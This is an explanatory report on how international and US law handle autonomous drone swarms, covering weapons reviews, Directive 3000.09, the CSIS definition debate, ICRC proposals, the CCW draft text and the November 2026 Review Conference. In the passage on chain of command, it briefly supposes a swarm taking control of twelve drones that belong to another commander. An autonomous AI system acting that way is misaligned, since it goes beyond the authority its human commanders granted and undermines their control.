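International law requires states to check new weapons before they use them, mainly through Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. States party to the protocol must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Verbruggen points out that this duty applies while the weapon is still under study or development.

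Reviewers normally examine a weapon with a known design, but a self-organising swarm may have a different leader, fewer members and different teams an hour after launch. In a swarm of nine drones, if any drone can lead and any of the other eight may be lost, there are 9 × 2⁸, or 2,304, combinations of leader and survivors. Engineers could simulate them all, but a swarm of 25 has about 419 million, before counting teams or network splits.

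The three kinds of hierarchy therefore need different reviews:

| | What reviewers can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hierarchy | The one planned arrangement, and what happens when a post falls vacant | When and where units will be lost |
| Hierarchy set by rule | The rule, the limits on any leader and a range of possible arrangements | Which arrangement will arise |
| Emergent hierarchy | Limits that apply whoever leads, and behaviour in a sample of tests | Which arrangements are possible, and why one arises |

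Limits on each drone matter most when reviewers cannot check every way the swarm might organise itself. If each drone is programmed not to strike outside an approved area, reviewers can test that limit without knowing which drone will lead. They also have to test whether the limit holds when a drone receives false satellite signals.

Approval can come with conditions, such as a maximum of nine drones, one version of the software and no mergers with other groups. Changing any of these could require another review. A swarm that keeps learning in the field is a particularly difficult case, because its software may have changed since reviewers tested it.

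Even a good review does not make every attack lawful. The commander still has to consider whether a specific attack in a specific place would distinguish civilians from military targets and avoid excessive harm to civilians.

### The American rules

The current version of Directive 3000.09 took effect on 25 January 2023 and was the first major update since 2012 (Scharre, 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). The directive sets out which systems need extra scrutiny from officials before development can begin. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, explains that it neither bans nor permits any particular type of autonomous weapon, although people often describe it as a ban on some.

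The directive also requires designs that keep each engagement within a time frame and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If a weapon can't do this, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A swarm that has lost its link can't get that input, so it would have to end the engagement. The rule resembles the lapsing permissions in the search example, though it leaves designers to decide how long a weapon may continue.

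On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum also places accountability at every level of command and requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor the results and correct them. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, which was due by 3 September, so nothing is known about how a new version would treat swarms.

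AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". For a swarm, this most naturally means that machines must stay within the authority people have given them. If drone 7 crashes, the swarm can elect drone 3 as leader as long as the commander allowed any drone to lead. Taking over twelve drones that belong to another commander probably exceeds that authority, even if both groups followed their software correctly.

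A stricter reading would require a person to appoint every leader inside the swarm. That would make the human chain of command clearer, but a swarm cut off by jamming could not replace a lost leader.

### Is orchestration software a weapon?

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" by itself after someone has switched it on. CSIS argues that people apply this definition mainly to drones and munitions, although the software that commands them may select the targets. It proposes a definition that covers any "agent" able to select and engage targets, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software that directs the force.

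A program at headquarters might select a truck and send its coordinates to a drone, which flies there and explodes. The program carries no warhead, and the drone does not select its target. Reviewers who examine the two separately could therefore conclude that neither is an autonomous weapon, even though together they choose and attack a target with no person involved.

The same problem can arise inside a swarm. When drone 7 selects a launcher and drone 4 attacks it, different machines perform the two functions. An auction spreads the selection further, because the outcome depends on bids from every drone. A definition based on a single agent would cover these cases only if reviewers treated the whole swarm as the agent.

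The formal definition in the CSIS proposal covers agents that can select and engage targets, but the explanation includes any agent in the military whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. The broader wording could cover programs that plan fuel deliveries or sort intelligence reports, and reviewers might then have less time to examine the programs that choose targets.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security), would rather update the existing definitions than write a new set. This position may be closer to that of CSIS than it appears. CSIS says that the existing definition depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, so the Pentagon could cover orchestration software by stating that "system" includes the program, the drones and the links between them. This small change to the text could greatly increase the number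 of reviews.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, by Horowitz and Kahn, argues that lawmakers need to ask how autonomous a weapon is, not simply whether it is autonomous. That question suits swarms well, because one group may choose its own leader and routes but not its targets, while another may have a fixed leader that selects every target without human approval. The second group organises itself less but needs closer scrutiny before anyone arms it.

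CSIS wants the Pentagon to own a common orchestration system and to start experimenting with autonomy now, in its own training exercises. The proposal is not intended to slow development.

### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty from 1980 with separate protocols for particular weapons. One of them banned blinding lasers before they came into wide use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a new protocol on autonomous weapons. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes two tiers:

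1. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of violating humanitarian law, including unpredictable ones and those that target people directly.
2. They would restrict the rest by limiting the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

How this would affect swarms depends on the meaning of "unpredictable". According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), a weapon is unpredictable if its operator can't foresee the result of an attack, whether the problem lies in the weapon's design or appears only in use. A swarm would therefore not be illegal just because its operator can't predict which drone will win an election.

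The definition leaves open how precise the prediction must be. Suppose nine drones may attack any of twelve enemy radars in a desert. The operator can predict that the drones will hit radars, but not which ones. The second tier seems to allow for such a weapon, since it limits types of target and not only individual targets. But the ICRC also objects that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what will be struck, or when and where. A strict reader could apply that objection to the radar example.

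The limit on scale matters especially for swarms. Commanders could cap the number of strikes and divide the total among the drones before launch, in the same way as the minutes of low flight over the village.

### What the draft text says

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft that a group of government experts has worked on for years, opens by describing a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A system still fits this description if a person has set the parameters of the target.

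This opening description does not mention swarms, but it could cover them. If the nine drones are a single combination, drone 7's choice and drone 4's strike belong to the same system. Orchestration software could be one of the technological components. Two groups that merge in flight are harder to fit under the description, because nobody integrated them before launch.

The wording may have changed since, as UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a later version dated 5 June 2026 and a final report from the experts. In a UN transcript, Turkey accepts the experts' text only as a technical reference. Turkey says that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control in every phase.

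Another part of the draft says that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines, a sentence that Stop Killer Robots welcomes in its March statement, *Box V* (2026). The same part refers to a "chain of human command and control". The word "human" matters for swarms because a state could not cite an order from a drone as a link in that chain.

In September the United States and Russia secured the removal of a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian article based mainly on a Guardian report, says that the two delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text. If the requirement had stayed and become binding, the strike that drone 7 ordered would have been unlawful unless a person had first checked the launcher.

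### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's member states met in Geneva for five days and finished early on Saturday, 21 November 2026. They gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. A News reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

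Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker. He supports a treaty, but his account of the wording is the most detailed:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.
- At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty.
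- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to both phrases in the Saturday proposal. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation had deliberately dragged out the talks, while the American delegation had looked for a statement that everyone could accept.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, counts around 100 states in favour of binding rules within a fairly short time and names three opponents. РБК-Україна gives further positions:

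| Position | States named |
|---|---|
| Wanted a binding treaty quickly and proposed formal negotiations | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama |
| Supported a new protocol or were open to one | China, Iran, Ukraine |
| Preferred a non-binding agreement | Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey |
| Opposed the proposed binding approach | Israel, Russia, United States |

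The European positions are less clear than they appear in the table, because the same article lists European countries and NATO members in general as open to a protocol. Some delegates who opposed a treaty thought existing humanitarian law was enough. The United States said Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but did not support a binding treaty.

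The conference president said the next two years should clarify which weapons humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In October, a UN General Assembly committee had approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a binding protocol. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as Løvold recommends, but it would not bind states that stayed out.
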